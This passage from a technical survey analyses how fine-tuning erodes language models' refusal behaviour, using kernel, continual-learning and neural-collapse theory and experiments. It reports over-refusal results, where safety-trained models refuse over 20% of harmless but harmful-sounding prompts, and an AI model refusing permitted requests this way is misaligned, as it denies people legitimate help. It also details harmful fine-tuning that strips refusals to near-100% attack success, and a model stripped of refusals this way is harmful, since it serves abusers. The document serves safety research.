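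Suppose a model has two features. The first is 1 for every request, and the second is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. A harmless request is $(1, 0)$ and a harmful one is $(1, 1)$, so their overlap is 1. The model can open its answer with "Sorry", with its usual "Sure", or with "The", which starts a direct answer. For harmless requests, these openings have logits of 0, 4 and 2. The harm feature adds 6 to the logit of "Sorry" and nothing to the others.

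The model is now trained only on harmless requests, all answered with "The". In the first step, $q - p$ is −0.016 for "Sorry", −0.867 for "Sure" and +0.883 for "The". Because the overlap is 1, the logits of the harmful request change by the same amounts, so its refusal logit falls even though the training data contained no harmful requests. The table shows the model over many small steps.

| Stage of training | Harmless request: probability of "The" | Harmful request: logit of "Sorry" | Harmful request: logit of "The" | Harmful request: probability of "Sorry" |
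|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 11.7% | 6.00 | 2.00 | 87% |
| Later | 98.3% | 5.70 | 5.30 | 60% |
| Later still | 99.8% | 5.32 | 6.68 | 20% |

The refusal logit falls by only 0.68, because the model rarely refused harmless requests and had little to unlearn there. Most of the damage comes from the logit for "The", which rises by 4.68. This resembles the logit-lens results of Guo and colleagues, in which the refusal logit still rose through the layers but the compliance logit overtook it. A probe would find the features intact, and the harm feature still adds 6 to the logit for "Sorry", because that feature was zero throughout the training data and its weights never changed.

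The spread is slow when the original margin is wide. Going from the table's second row to its third takes about eight times as many steps as reaching the second, because the gradient shrinks once the model fits its data.

### Does this apply to a whole network?

Fine-tuning rarely trains only the last matrix, and a typical LoRA setup doesn't train it at all. The same reasoning can still apply if the network stays close to its starting weights $\theta_0$. One then approximates its logits $f$ by a straight line in the weights:

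$$f(x;\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + J(x)\,\Delta\theta, \qquad K(x',x) = J(x')\,J(x)^{\top}$$

$J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to every trained weight, and it replaces the fixed features. $K$, called the *neural tangent kernel*, replaces the overlap between those features. Hidden states can change in this approximation, but too little to alter the derivatives much.

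Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this account on 14 language tasks and found that it often held when they phrased the task as predicting a missing word. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation. Neither result concerns refusal, and a model that has lost most of its general knowledge in fine-tuning is unlikely to have stayed close to its linear approximation.

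Over-refusal, the opposite problem, provides the best evidence that refusals spread through overlap. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to refuse most harmful prompts, but they also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The two refusal rates rose together as safety training went on. Partway through training, one small Qwen model had about a 10% probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes.

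Lu and colleagues estimated $K$ for the first token of the answer, using 25 prompts of each kind. The coupling between harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high from the start and stayed fairly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes the same pattern in other networks, with a stable similarity term and a gradient term that changes during training. However, the coupling score is a matrix norm, so it has no sign. A high score means that training on one prompt strongly affects the other, but not necessarily that it makes the same answer more likely.

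An intervention supports the explanation more directly. Before safety training, Lu and colleagues trained the lower layers to push apart the hidden states of harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful. Safety training then caused fewer unnecessary refusals. The harmless prompts came from XSTest, which is also one of their five tests of over-refusal, so that test is less convincing than the others. If refusals can spread to harmless prompts this way, compliance can presumably spread to harmful ones, although Lu and colleagues did not train the models in that direction.

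### Deleting rules from a small language

The fixed-feature model predicts a fast change in behavior, but it can't predict when the features will change because it assumes they never do. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured both changes in an artificial language called the *Random Hierarchy Model*. Each sequence starts from one hidden symbol, which a rule expands into a pair of symbols. Other rules then expand each of those into another pair, and after four levels there are 16 visible tokens. There are 24 possible symbols, and in the main experiment each has six alternative expansions, called synonyms, at every level. No pair belongs to two symbols, so every valid sequence can be parsed in only one way.

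The team pretrained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on this language for a million steps. They then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six expansion rules for each symbol. Nothing in the fine-tuning data explicitly penalized the omitted rules, and there were no new rules to learn.

To measure behavior, the team let the model write sequences, parsed them with the original grammar and counted how often it used a deleted rule. This is the generation probe, and it starts at 50%. To measure features, they took a sequence $x$ made of kept rules and replaced one expansion with a deleted synonym, which gave a sequence $Rx$ with the same hidden symbol. They then compared the model's standardized hidden states $\hat h$ for the two sequences:

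$$q^R = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(Rx)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the number of features in the hidden state. The score is close to 1 when the model represents the two synonyms similarly. The team also computed the score for sequences with different hidden symbols, which gives the value to expect if the model no longer recognizes the deleted expression as a synonym.

Early in fine-tuning, the model almost stopped generating deleted rules at every level, while $q^R$ stayed near 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more steps. In between, the model could still use deleted rules in its context. When the earlier part of a sequence contained deleted rules but the correct continuation used kept ones, its predictions were close to the best possible. They became worse at about the time $q^R$ fell.

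### How long suppression takes

The fixed-feature model explains part of the timing. At the lowest level, a token originally has about six possible partners, each with probability 1/6. After the restriction, three of them have probability 1/3 and the other three have probability 0. Every probability has changed by 1/6, so the squared changes add up to

$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{keep}}} - \frac{1}{m}$$

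where $m$ is the original number of expansions and $m_{\text{keep}}$ the number kept. A rule higher in the hierarchy affects a visible token only through further random choices, which dilute its effect. For level $\ell$ and a vocabulary of $v$ symbols, Luo and colleagues estimate the typical change in a token's probability as

$$\delta_\ell \approx \frac{\sqrt{1-(m_{\text{keep}}/m)^{\ell}}}{\sqrt{v}\; m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}}$$

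If suppression time is inversely proportional to the size of the first step, it grows roughly as $m_{\text{keep}}^{\ell/2}$. The measured curves for the four levels lined up when the team divided time by this factor. With three rules kept, suppression at the top level should take 5.2 times as long as at the bottom.

The agreement is a little less precise than it looks. The simple scaling drops the square root in the numerator, which is a good approximation only if few of the rules survive. If half survive, the full formula predicts a ratio of 3.8 instead of 5.2.

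The team also trained the linear approximation of the same transformer. It matched the real network's timing at the bottom level but was slower at every higher one. So the real network adapted its features early in fine-tuning, even though its representations of the synonyms stayed alike. The fixed-feature derivation justifies the scaling only for the lowest level, and the team leaves open why the scaling also works at higher levels. This limitation matters for refusal, which usually depends on what a whole request means rather than on a pair of neighboring tokens.

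### Why the features drift

Luo and colleagues argue that the slow loss comes from noise. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, so its gradient differs from the average over all the data. If the average gradient neither protects nor damages the features of deleted rules, these random differences still move the weights, and the features slowly degrade.

The argument makes a prediction about the learning rate. The optimizer they used, Adam, rescales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly $\eta$ per step, whatever the size of the gradient. If every step goes in the same direction, the weight has moved $\eta t$ after $t$ steps. If the direction is random, the steps partly cancel and the typical displacement is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Reaching a displacement $D$ therefore takes

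$$t_{\text{steady}} = \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} = \frac{D^2}{\eta^2}$$

Suppose each step moves a weight by 0.0001 and the weight has to move 0.01 in total. This takes 100 steps if the movement is steady and 10,000 if it is random. Halving the learning rate doubles the steady case to 200 steps and quadruples the random case to 40,000.

Both predictions held for the three learning rates tested, which spanned a factor of ten. Curves for the generation of deleted rules coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and curves for $q^R$ coincided when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. The weights' distance from their pretrained values also followed the random pattern late in training.

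The features might still have been lost because training kept pushing down tokens the model had already stopped writing. To test this, the team removed a token from the training loss once its logit was more than 8 below the highest one. Generation of deleted rules then leveled off at a small value, but $q^R$ fell along the same curve as before, so continued suppression was not the cause.

Two changes to the training procedure altered the slow process without affecting the fast one. *Weight decay* shrinks every weight by a fraction $\eta\lambda$ at each step, and a pull toward the old parameters moves every weight back toward its pretrained value by the same fraction:

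$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta, \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\lambda\,(\theta_0 - \theta)$$

Weight decay and a pull toward the old parameters each take about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps to have their full effect. Strong weight decay made the features disappear earlier because it steadily moved the weights away from their pretrained values. A strong pull toward the old parameters preserved the features for the whole run, yet the model still stopped generating deleted rules. Suppressing the rules evidently requires only a small change in the weights, which the training gradient can maintain against the pull.

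### Was the information really gone?

A fall in $q^R$ means the model has begun to represent deleted synonyms differently from kept ones, but the hidden symbol may still be decodable. Luo and colleagues also found the same timing with linear probes, but they fitted the probes only to sequences with kept rules and tested them on sequences with deleted ones. These probes share the weakness of a frozen probe, and a probe refitted on sequences with deleted rules could conceivably have kept decoding the symbol for longer.

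Relearning speed gives some independent evidence that features are lost. The team resumed training on the full grammar from different points in fine-tuning and counted the steps until the deleted rules returned. From a checkpoint between the fast and slow changes, the model relearned the three higher levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them. From the last checkpoint, it kept this advantage only for the top level. This is close to the savings comparison that studies of relearned refusals lack, though it comes from one random seed. Those studies also couldn't treat slow relearning as proof that features are missing. Here, relearning started to take longer while probe accuracy was still near 100%, because the deleted rules had become so improbable that undoing the suppression took extra steps.

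### Bilingual text and code

Luo and colleagues tested whether natural language behaves the same way by pretraining a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched randomly between English and French from sentence to sentence, then fine-tuning it on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French well before the hundredth step. To measure its features, they compared its hidden states for intact French sentences with those for French sentences with their middle words shuffled. The two became much more similar only after about a hundred steps, which suggests that the model was losing its features for French. Until then, it relearned French almost immediately when retrained, but after a thousand steps it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never been trained on French.

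Fine-tuning on French alone gave the same pattern, and so did English paired with Turkish, which shares much less structure with English. But the gap between the two changes was far smaller than in the artificial language. The team used only one fine-tuning learning rate here, so the bilingual results don't test whether noise caused the slower loss. They then trained two Qwen code models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, and saw a similar separation only in some cases.

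### Features that move from the first step

An older theory predicts that features change immediately. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed a network with a feature matrix $B$ and a head $v$, both trainable:

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x$$

For a squared error and training inputs $x_i$ with errors $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$, a small gradient step changes the features of any input $x$ by

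$$\Delta(Bx) = -2\eta\, v \sum_i r_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs that resemble the training data but not those of inputs orthogonal to all the training inputs. The head adjusts to the new features and so fits the unchanged ones less well. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion* and prove that, for a poorly initialized head, it causes errors outside the training data even with an arbitrarily small learning rate. These errors persist throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't avoid them.

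In experiments with image classifiers, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on images like the training data, compared with 82.9% for training only the head. On images from different sources, full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training only the head averaged 66.2%. As predicted, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. On one dataset, however, the average distances were 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones, so the features of unfamiliar images moved almost as far.

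Fine-tuning distorts features more when the head fits badly at the start. When Kumar and colleagues trained the head first and then the whole network, features on that dataset moved about 20 times less, and average accuracy on unfamiliar images rose to 68.9%. A chat model begins fine-tuning with a readout that already suits ordinary requests fairly well, so by analogy, benign data should distort its features only a little. Harmful data conflict with the readout on the prompts they contain, so they should move the features of harmful prompts further. Leong and colleagues saw this in Llama-2, where training on harmful answers moved the features of harmful prompts much more than those of harmless ones.

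Features can distort rapidly without representation forgetting. In the formula above, every feature vector moves along the same direction, $v$, by differing amounts. If harmful and harmless prompts overlap equally with the training data, both groups move together, which is a feature translation. The groups become harder to separate only if the step moves one toward the other. Kumar and colleagues measured how far features moved and how well the network performed, but not whether a refit probe could still separate the unfamiliar classes, so their results are compatible with a long delay before any information is lost.

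### How well does refusal fit?

Benign fine-tuning resembles the deletion of rules in that Alpaca contains almost no refusals, just as the restricted language contains no deleted rules, and neither penalizes what it leaves out. The resemblance is weaker for refusals of harmful prompts. Before the restriction, the artificial-language model used the rules that were later deleted half the time in contexts that still appeared in fine-tuning, so the first step had a large difference to correct. A chat model almost never refuses the requests in Alpaca, so its old and new outputs differ mainly in style and choice of opening, and compliance has to spread to harmful prompts through overlap, as in the worked example. The formula for $m_{\text{keep}}$ does not predict how fast that happens.

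Harmful fine-tuning differs more from the experiment because its targets contradict the model's existing behavior. A model that refuses a harmful request with probability 0.99 is now trained on an answer that starts by complying, so $q - p$ is close to its maximum and refusal should disappear very quickly. The effect on the features is harder to predict. The average gradient now comes from harmful prompts and may act directly on the features that mark them. It might erase a distinction that no longer affects the opening of the answer, or it might preserve much of it, since a model has to represent that a request is about poison to write about poison.

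In one experiment, Luo and colleagues redrew all the expansion rules at a single level of the grammar. Early in training, the model's hidden states became less sensitive to the affected symbols, and it relearned them only much later. The average gradient can therefore change features quickly when the data contradict old knowledge. However, their probe used the new grammar, so it doesn't establish that the old representations were gone. Redrawing rules also changes what the inputs mean, whereas harmful fine-tuning changes only how the model should respond to them.

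Luo and colleagues did not measure refusal in any of their models, and existing studies of refusal mostly cover the behavioral half of the predicted time course. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) tracked a Qwen model while it trained on mathematics mixed with harmful examples. The share of safe answers and the model's confidence in tokens that signal a safe reply fell together. Both measure output, so they can't show whether features degraded later. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* followed attack success rate over 20 passes through harmful data but did not probe hidden states.

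*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports the longest relevant series of hidden-state measurements, which ends at 400 harmful training examples with the harmfulness score almost unchanged. The two-timescale account predicts this result, but so does any account in which features are robust. A few hundred examples amount to few training steps, so the features may not have had time to drift.

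Two results fit slow drift less well. Leong and colleagues' frozen probes failed in the upper layers after only ten harmful examples, and Granite Guardian's features reportedly collapsed after 2,000 harmless ones. If either result reflects a real loss of features, the loss came surprisingly early and probably had a cause other than accumulated noise.

### What would settle the question

The shape of the ASR curve alone is a poor test. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) predicts that the loss of alignment grows at first as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time would multiply the loss by 16. In the fixed-feature model, logits start to change in direct proportion to time. But ASR can accelerate even then. If the threshold in the earlier one-feature example rises by one unit every hundred steps, the share of harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse goes from 2%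 to 16%, 50% and 84%. Researchers would have to track the refusal margin itself to see whether it starts to move linearly. (The fourth-power result is formally a lower bound, so a faster, linear start would not contradict it.)

A better test would follow one model far beyond the point where it stops refusing. At logarithmically spaced checkpoints, researchers would record its ASR, refusal margin and the AUROC of a refit probe on matched prompts. They would repeat the run at several constant learning rates, once with benign data and once with harmful data.

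| Measurement | Prediction of the two-timescale account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| ASR and refit probe over time | ASR levels off first, and the probe declines much later | The probe declines with ASR or before it |
| ASR at several learning rates | Curves coincide when plotted against $\eta t$ | Curves fail to coincide |
| Refit probe at several learning rates | Curves coincide when plotted against $\eta^2 t$ | Curves coincide against $\eta t$, as steady erosion by the average gradient would produce |
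| Strong pull toward the original weights | The probe's decline comes later or not at all, but ASR rises as before | The pull has the same effect on both |
| Probe for another property that the training data don't use | It declines at about the same time as the harm probe | Only the harm probe declines |

The last comparison would distinguish drift from damage specific to harm features. In the artificial language, representations at the three levels tested began to decay at similar times, as expected from undirected noise. For a chat model, the control could be the language of a prompt or a topic missing from the fine-tuning data.

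Most developers lower the learning rate during training, which affects the fast and slow processes differently. With a varying rate $\eta_t$, the fast process should follow $\sum_t \eta_t$ and the slow one $\sum_t \eta_t^2$, so many small steps late in training add far more to the first sum than to the second. Luo and colleagues used fresh data at every step. Repeated passes over a few hundred examples could produce different noise, so a refusal experiment that reuses a small dataset might miss the slow decline even if their explanation is right.

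## Do theories built for tasks apply to a safety constraint?

Research on continual learning also offers theories about which new tasks do the most damage and how much of that damage a few stored examples can prevent. These theories describe a network that learns one task and then another, but refusal applies to only a small share of requests, and the model learned it alongside answering the rest. Some of the theories' predictions still apply to refusal, though several of their assumptions do not.

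### Similar inputs, different answers

In a *teacher-student model*, a fixed network (the teacher) defines the correct outputs, and a second network (the student) learns to reproduce them. Each teacher defines a task, so researchers can set exactly how similar two tasks are by setting how similar their teachers are.

Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, uses the simplest possible student, a single weight matrix $W$. A short list of hidden causes $s$ generates both the input and the correct output of each task:

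$$x = A_\mu s, \qquad y^{*} = B_\mu s, \qquad \mu = 1, 2$$

*Feature similarity* $\rho_a$ is the correlation between the entries of $A_1$ and $A_2$, and *readout similarity* $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the entries of $B_1$ and $B_2$. When $\rho_a = 1$ and $\rho_b = 0$, the second task requires unrelated outputs for familiar inputs.

The student learns task 1 completely and then task 2. Its *retention* is the error of an untrained student on task 1 minus its own error on task 1 at the end. If we scale the untrained student's error to 1, a retention of 1 is perfect memory, and a negative retention means the student would have done better to learn nothing. When the input has many more dimensions than $s$, the average retention is

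$$R = 1 - \rho_a^2\,\big(\rho_a^2 - 2\rho_a\rho_b + 1\big)$$

The subtracted term is the student's final error on task 1. Given a task 1 input, the student should produce $B_1 s$ but now produces roughly $(1-\rho_a^2)B_1 s + \rho_a B_2 s$, because training on task 2 removed part of the task 1 answer and added part of the task 2 answer.

| Feature similarity | Readout similarity | Retention of task 1 |
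|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −3 |

Similar inputs with dissimilar readouts therefore cause the damage, while new inputs with familiar readouts cause none. The last row has a negative correlation, which Hiratani's analysis sets aside, but it is easy to confirm. A student that learns the opposite output for the same inputs misses the old answer by twice its size, so its squared error is 4. The formula also reproduces the finding of Ramasesh and colleagues that intermediate similarity causes the most forgetting, though only weakly, since retention with identical readouts never falls below 0.94.

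Hiratani found the same pattern in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer, trained on images of handwritten digits with outputs computed from each digit's binary code. The network retained most of its performance on the first task when the second task shuffled the pixels, but retention fell below zero when the second task changed how the outputs were computed from the code.

Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, had reached the same conclusion with another one-layer linear student, which forgot least when the inputs overlapped little and the teachers were similar. They also describe an *overshoot*, in which the student forgets much of task 1 and then recovers part of it as training on task 2 continues. A single measurement soon after the switch can therefore exaggerate the lasting loss.

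Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, used a student with a hidden layer. They varied both similarities in simulations, since their equations cover only feature similarity. When the two similarities had a fixed sum, forgetting was worst if they were about equal. In Hiratani's formula, by contrast, forgetting for a sum of 1 is worst when all of it is feature similarity. The results probably differ because Lee and colleagues give each task its own output head, so learning a new task never overwrites the old task's head. A chat model uses the same output matrix to write refusals and recipes, so the models with shared outputs are the better guide.

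Fine-tuning a chat model can change its features and its readout at once. Neither kind of student can show which would fail first, because each can forget in only one way. Hiratani's linear student has no hidden layer, so it has no learned features to lose and all its forgetting is readout forgetting. The student with two heads keeps its old head fixed during task 2, so its errors on task 1 can rise only if the features beneath that head change.

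### Is refusal the worst case?

Harmful fine-tuning comes close to the last row of the table. The requests resemble those the model used to refuse, and the new data train the model to give the opposite response. The predicted result is that the model will comply as firmly as it once refused, which is worse than forgetting. This matches attack success rates near 100%, but we would expect the same result without any theory, because the model is trained directly on the opposite answer.

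Benign fine-tuning seems to belong there too. Suppose task 1 is to refuse harmful requests and task 2 is to answer harmless ones. The two kinds of request share much of their wording and form, so feature similarity is high, but they call for opposite responses, so the readouts are opposed.

However, the retention formula assumes a student that has never seen task 2. A chat model could already answer harmless requests before the fine-tuning began. Hiratani's general result for the weights after task 2 shows why this matters:

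$$W_2 = W_1\big(I - U_2U_2^{\top}\big) + B_2A_2^{+}$$

Here $U_2U_2^{\top}$ projects onto the directions the new inputs occupy, and $A_2^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $A_2$. If the student already gives the right outputs for the new inputs, then $W_1A_2 = B_2$. The second term then equals $W_1U_2U_2^{\top}$, and the two terms add up to $W_1$. The student therefore doesn't change, however similar the old and new inputs are.

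So the opposition between refusing and answering can't by itself explain why benign data erode refusal. The damage must come from how the new data change the model's answers to harmless requests, as in the fixed-feature model of the previous section. One could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on the same harmless requests, one with the model's own answers, which leave it almost nothing to learn, and the other with another writer's answers. Only the second copy should lose much of its refusal behavior.

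A single correlation is also a poor summary of how similar two requests are to a model. If the feature similarity were exactly 1 and the readouts were opposite, no matrix $W$ could work for both tasks. The original chat model handled both, so at least one feature must have differed between them. A model's representations of a request for a poison and a request for a pesticide might be 99% the same and still differ in the feature that determines whether it refuses. An average over all features would make the two requests look almost identical.

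### Where old classes go after neural collapse

Lanzillotta and colleagues start from *neural collapse*, a pattern that classifiers develop when training continues after the training loss has reached zero. The hidden states of each class contract to their mean. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the weights of the head line up with them. Three class means, for example, form the corners of an equilateral triangle. The $K$ centered means span only $K-1$ dimensions. This span is the *active subspace*, the only part of the hidden state that the head uses.

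When the network learns a new task without replay, the new classes take over the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues propose that the old classes then behave like inputs the network has never seen, whose average hidden state has no component in that subspace. On CIFAR-100, the projections of the old classes' means onto the active subspace collapsed soon after each task change, to the size of those for classes the network had not yet learned.

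Whatever still separates the old classes must then lie mostly outside the active subspace. The head ignores these directions, so the training loss gives no reason to change them, and only weight decay acts on them. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay $\lambda$ and collapse from step $t_0$ onward, Theorem 1 states that the mean and variance of an old class follow

$$\mu_c(t) = (1-\eta\lambda)^{t-t_0}\,\mu_c^{\perp}(t_0), \qquad \sigma_c^2(t) \in \Theta\big(\beta_t + (1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)}\big)$$

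$\mu_c^{\perp}$ is the part of the mean outside the active subspace, $\beta_t$ is the squared length of the new class means, and $\Theta$ means "grows or shrinks at this rate, up to constant factors". Theorem 2 turns this into a bound on how well a linear classifier can separate two old classes. It uses a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the squared distance between their means divided by their total variance:

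$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2)} \in \Theta\!\left(\left(\frac{\beta_t}{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2(t-t_0)}} + 1\right)^{-1}\right)$$

Weight decay shrinks the distance between the old class means, and new class means with larger norms add noise. With no weight decay and no growth in $\beta_t$, the old classes can stay separable indefinitely. Weight decay erases old features, but it also protects them by keeping $\beta_t$ from growing.

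The erasure is very slow. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, $\eta$ was 0.1 and $\lambda$ was 0.0001, so the old means would take about 69,000 steps to shrink by half. Each task lasted only about 15,600 steps, enough to shrink them by 14%. For a language model with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a weight decay of 0.01, the half-life would be about 3.5 million steps. The theory therefore implies that the features that mark harm should easily outlast a few hundred fine-tuning steps. That agrees with most of the probe results, but the theory predicts the same for any feature the new data don't use, whether or not it relates to safety.

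The exact rate is somewhat doubtful because the proof treats hidden states as if they were proportional to the weights. In a plain ten-layer network, shrinking every weight by 1% shrinks the output by almost 10%, while normalization layers can cancel most of the shrinkage. The proof also derives the claim that gradients don't change the outside directions for inputs in the training data, then applies it to old inputs, which are no longer in that data. An update can leave the hidden states of the training inputs unchanged and still move those of the old inputs. Luo and colleagues attributed slow feature loss to this kind of undirected movement, which Theorem 1 leaves out.

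### What a few stored examples preserve

With replay, the stored examples keep the old classes in the training loss, so they retain a place in the active subspace. Lanzillotta and colleagues model an old class as a mixture. A share $\pi$ behaves as if the network had kept all the old data, and the rest behaves as if it had kept none. Their Theorem 3 then gives, in the limit of long training,

$$\text{SNR} \to \Theta(r^2), \qquad r = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

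Any store that isn't empty therefore preserves some separability forever.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It relies on the mixture hypothesis, which already assumes that even a tiny store of examples makes $\pi$ greater than zero. The preserved amount can also be negligible. If $\pi$ is 0.05 and the hidden constant is 1, the SNR is about 0.003, and a bound that low guarantees only about 51% accuracy on two equally common classes. The result also requires *task-balanced* batches, with equally many examples from every task. With one old task and one new one, even a few stored examples would make up half of every batch, so the result does not cover a developer who mixes 1% safety data into a fine-tuning set. Below a critical share, rare classes can suffer *minority collapse*, in which the head's weights for them become indistinguishable.

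Replay does not always prevent large losses in practice. One variant of the CIFAR-100 experiment reduced the hidden state to ten features for 100 classes. With 5% of the old data kept for replay, accuracy on old classes fell 52 points with a shared head and 26 points with refit probes. This variant is relevant to language models because they also have more output tokens than features. Each class's features still collapsed to their mean, but the angles between the class means became uneven.

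The output layer needs far more stored data than the features do, and neural collapse helps explain why. The features of a small set of stored examples collapse especially tightly, so the output layer is trained on almost a single point for each old class. The unstored examples of that class still vary in many directions, and the training loss does not constrain how the output layer weights those directions.

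A small example shows the effect. Let a hidden state have two features, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first averages 2 for harmful prompts and −2 for harmless ones, and the second averages 0 for both. In the store, every harmful example has collapsed to $(2, 0)$ and every harmless one to $(-2, 0)$. A head that scores prompts by $h_1 + k h_2$ sorts the stored examples perfectly for any $k$. On all other prompts its accuracy is

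$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}\right)$$

which is 97.7% for $k = 0$, 74% for $k = 3$ and 58% for $k = 10$. A refit probe trained on enough ordinary prompts would find $k = 0$ and score 97.7% every time.

Lanzillotta and colleagues checked this explanation by building classifiers directly from the means and covariances of each class. Accuracy dropped when they replaced the true means with those of the stored examples, which lie too far from the center. It also dropped sharply when they ignored the true covariance.

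The theory is less informative about pretrained networks, which showed almost no deep forgetting even with very little replay. Yet they reached neural collapse sooner than networks trained from scratch, so collapse alone can't explain the loss of old features. Perhaps pretraining had already separated the old classes through features that learning later tasks did not require changing. Refusal could be a similar case, since some base models separate harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training.

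### Does refusal meet the assumptions?

It is unclear what the classes would be. If they are refusing and answering, a benign dataset contains only one of them. A single class spans an active subspace of zero dimensions, so the theorems are vacuous. If the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary, the theory applies at least in form, but no class corresponds to harmful requests, because the answer to a harmful request might begin with any of several tokens, most of which also occur in answers to harmless requests.

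The hypothesis about forgotten data fits worst. Lanzillotta and colleagues prove that, after neural collapse, a network's output for inputs from outside the training distribution is uniform on average, favoring no class. But an eroded chat model favors answering harmful requests, and often does so fluently and in detail. Its upper layers represent these requests among the harmless ones, rather than in a region that the readout ignores.

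The assumption of training to convergence also fits refusal erosion poorly. Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its refusals after full fine-tuning on only 100 examples. A text-generating model also rarely reaches zero loss on new data, because most prompts have many acceptable answers. Lanzillotta and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis neglects the early phase of training, which they think is likely central to the onset of forgetting. Because the predicted decay is so slow, most of the change in refusal probably occurs before the theory begins to apply.

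All these theories also assume that the old task is known. The image researchers could fit their probes to the complete old dataset, but nobody has a complete dataset of harmful requests, and a company that fine-tunes an open model may not have the developer's safety data. Stored examples can represent an old image class because the rest of the class looks much like them, but stored requests about weapons and drugs that the model refused may not represent requests about a new kind of fraud well.

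### When the old task is a rule for rare inputs

Retention, SNR and accuracy are all averages, which makes them poor standards for a safety rule. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a model that stops refusing entirely loses 0.01 percentage points of accuracy over all requests. Under any method that weights old and new accuracy by how often each kind of request occurs, almost any improvement elsewhere would outweigh that loss.

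Averaging only over harmful requests helps, but someone who wants a harmful answer can choose what to ask. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a user tries 100 versions of one, each with an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In practice the versions would not be independent, and a determined user would concentrate on the kind of request the model handles worst.

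Small changes in the features therefore matter more for refusal than for image classes. Suppose that fine-tuning moves the harmful and harmless groups from four standard deviations apart to three. With a threshold halfway between them, accuracy falls from 97.7% to 93.3%, which might count as minor forgetting in image classification, but the share of harmful requests that get through nearly triples, from 2.3% to 6.7%. A bound on the SNR is even less informative about disguised requests, because it depends only on means and variances, and the dangerous prompts are the ones far from the mean.

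A safety rule also differs from a previously learned image classification task, in which each class has its own examples and errors. The rule determines which requests a model should refuse and, by implication, which it should answer, so where the boundary lies matters as much as whether there is one.

### One example against the theory

Earlier experiments restored refusal with ten safety examples, and Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, restored it with one. They trained eroded models for ten passes on a single question about bypassing security checks, paired with a short refusal. These results are unexpected if small stores of examples can't realign an output layer.

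| Zhang and colleagues: model | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after 100 harmful examples | ASR after one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

After repair, models that had also learned to write database queries, solve mathematics problems or summarize conversations kept those skills, so they had not simply stopped answering. A Llama-2 model fine-tuned only on database queries scored the same on 80 open-ended questions before and after its repair. The earlier few-example repairs were not checked as well.

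The choice of example mattered. On Llama-2, any one of three general refusals cut the ASR from 95.2% to 0.3% or less, while a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about tailored financial advice left it at 15.2%. Even so, the malware refusal alone made the model decline many other kinds of harmful request, so the eroded model must have treated those requests as related to the example. Zhang and colleagues did not run the same repair on a model without safety training, so the model may have learned this relation in pretraining.

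Their explanation is that refusal has low rank. They take the gradient of the loss on safety data with respect to each weight matrix, find its singular values $\sigma_i$, and compute the share of its energy in the $k$ largest:

$$\text{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Twenty directions out of thousands held between 86% and 95% of the energy in four models. The gradient from one general refusal overlapped strongly with the average gradient from 256 refusals, at 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument from these results is that one example points the model in nearly the same direction as the whole safety set.

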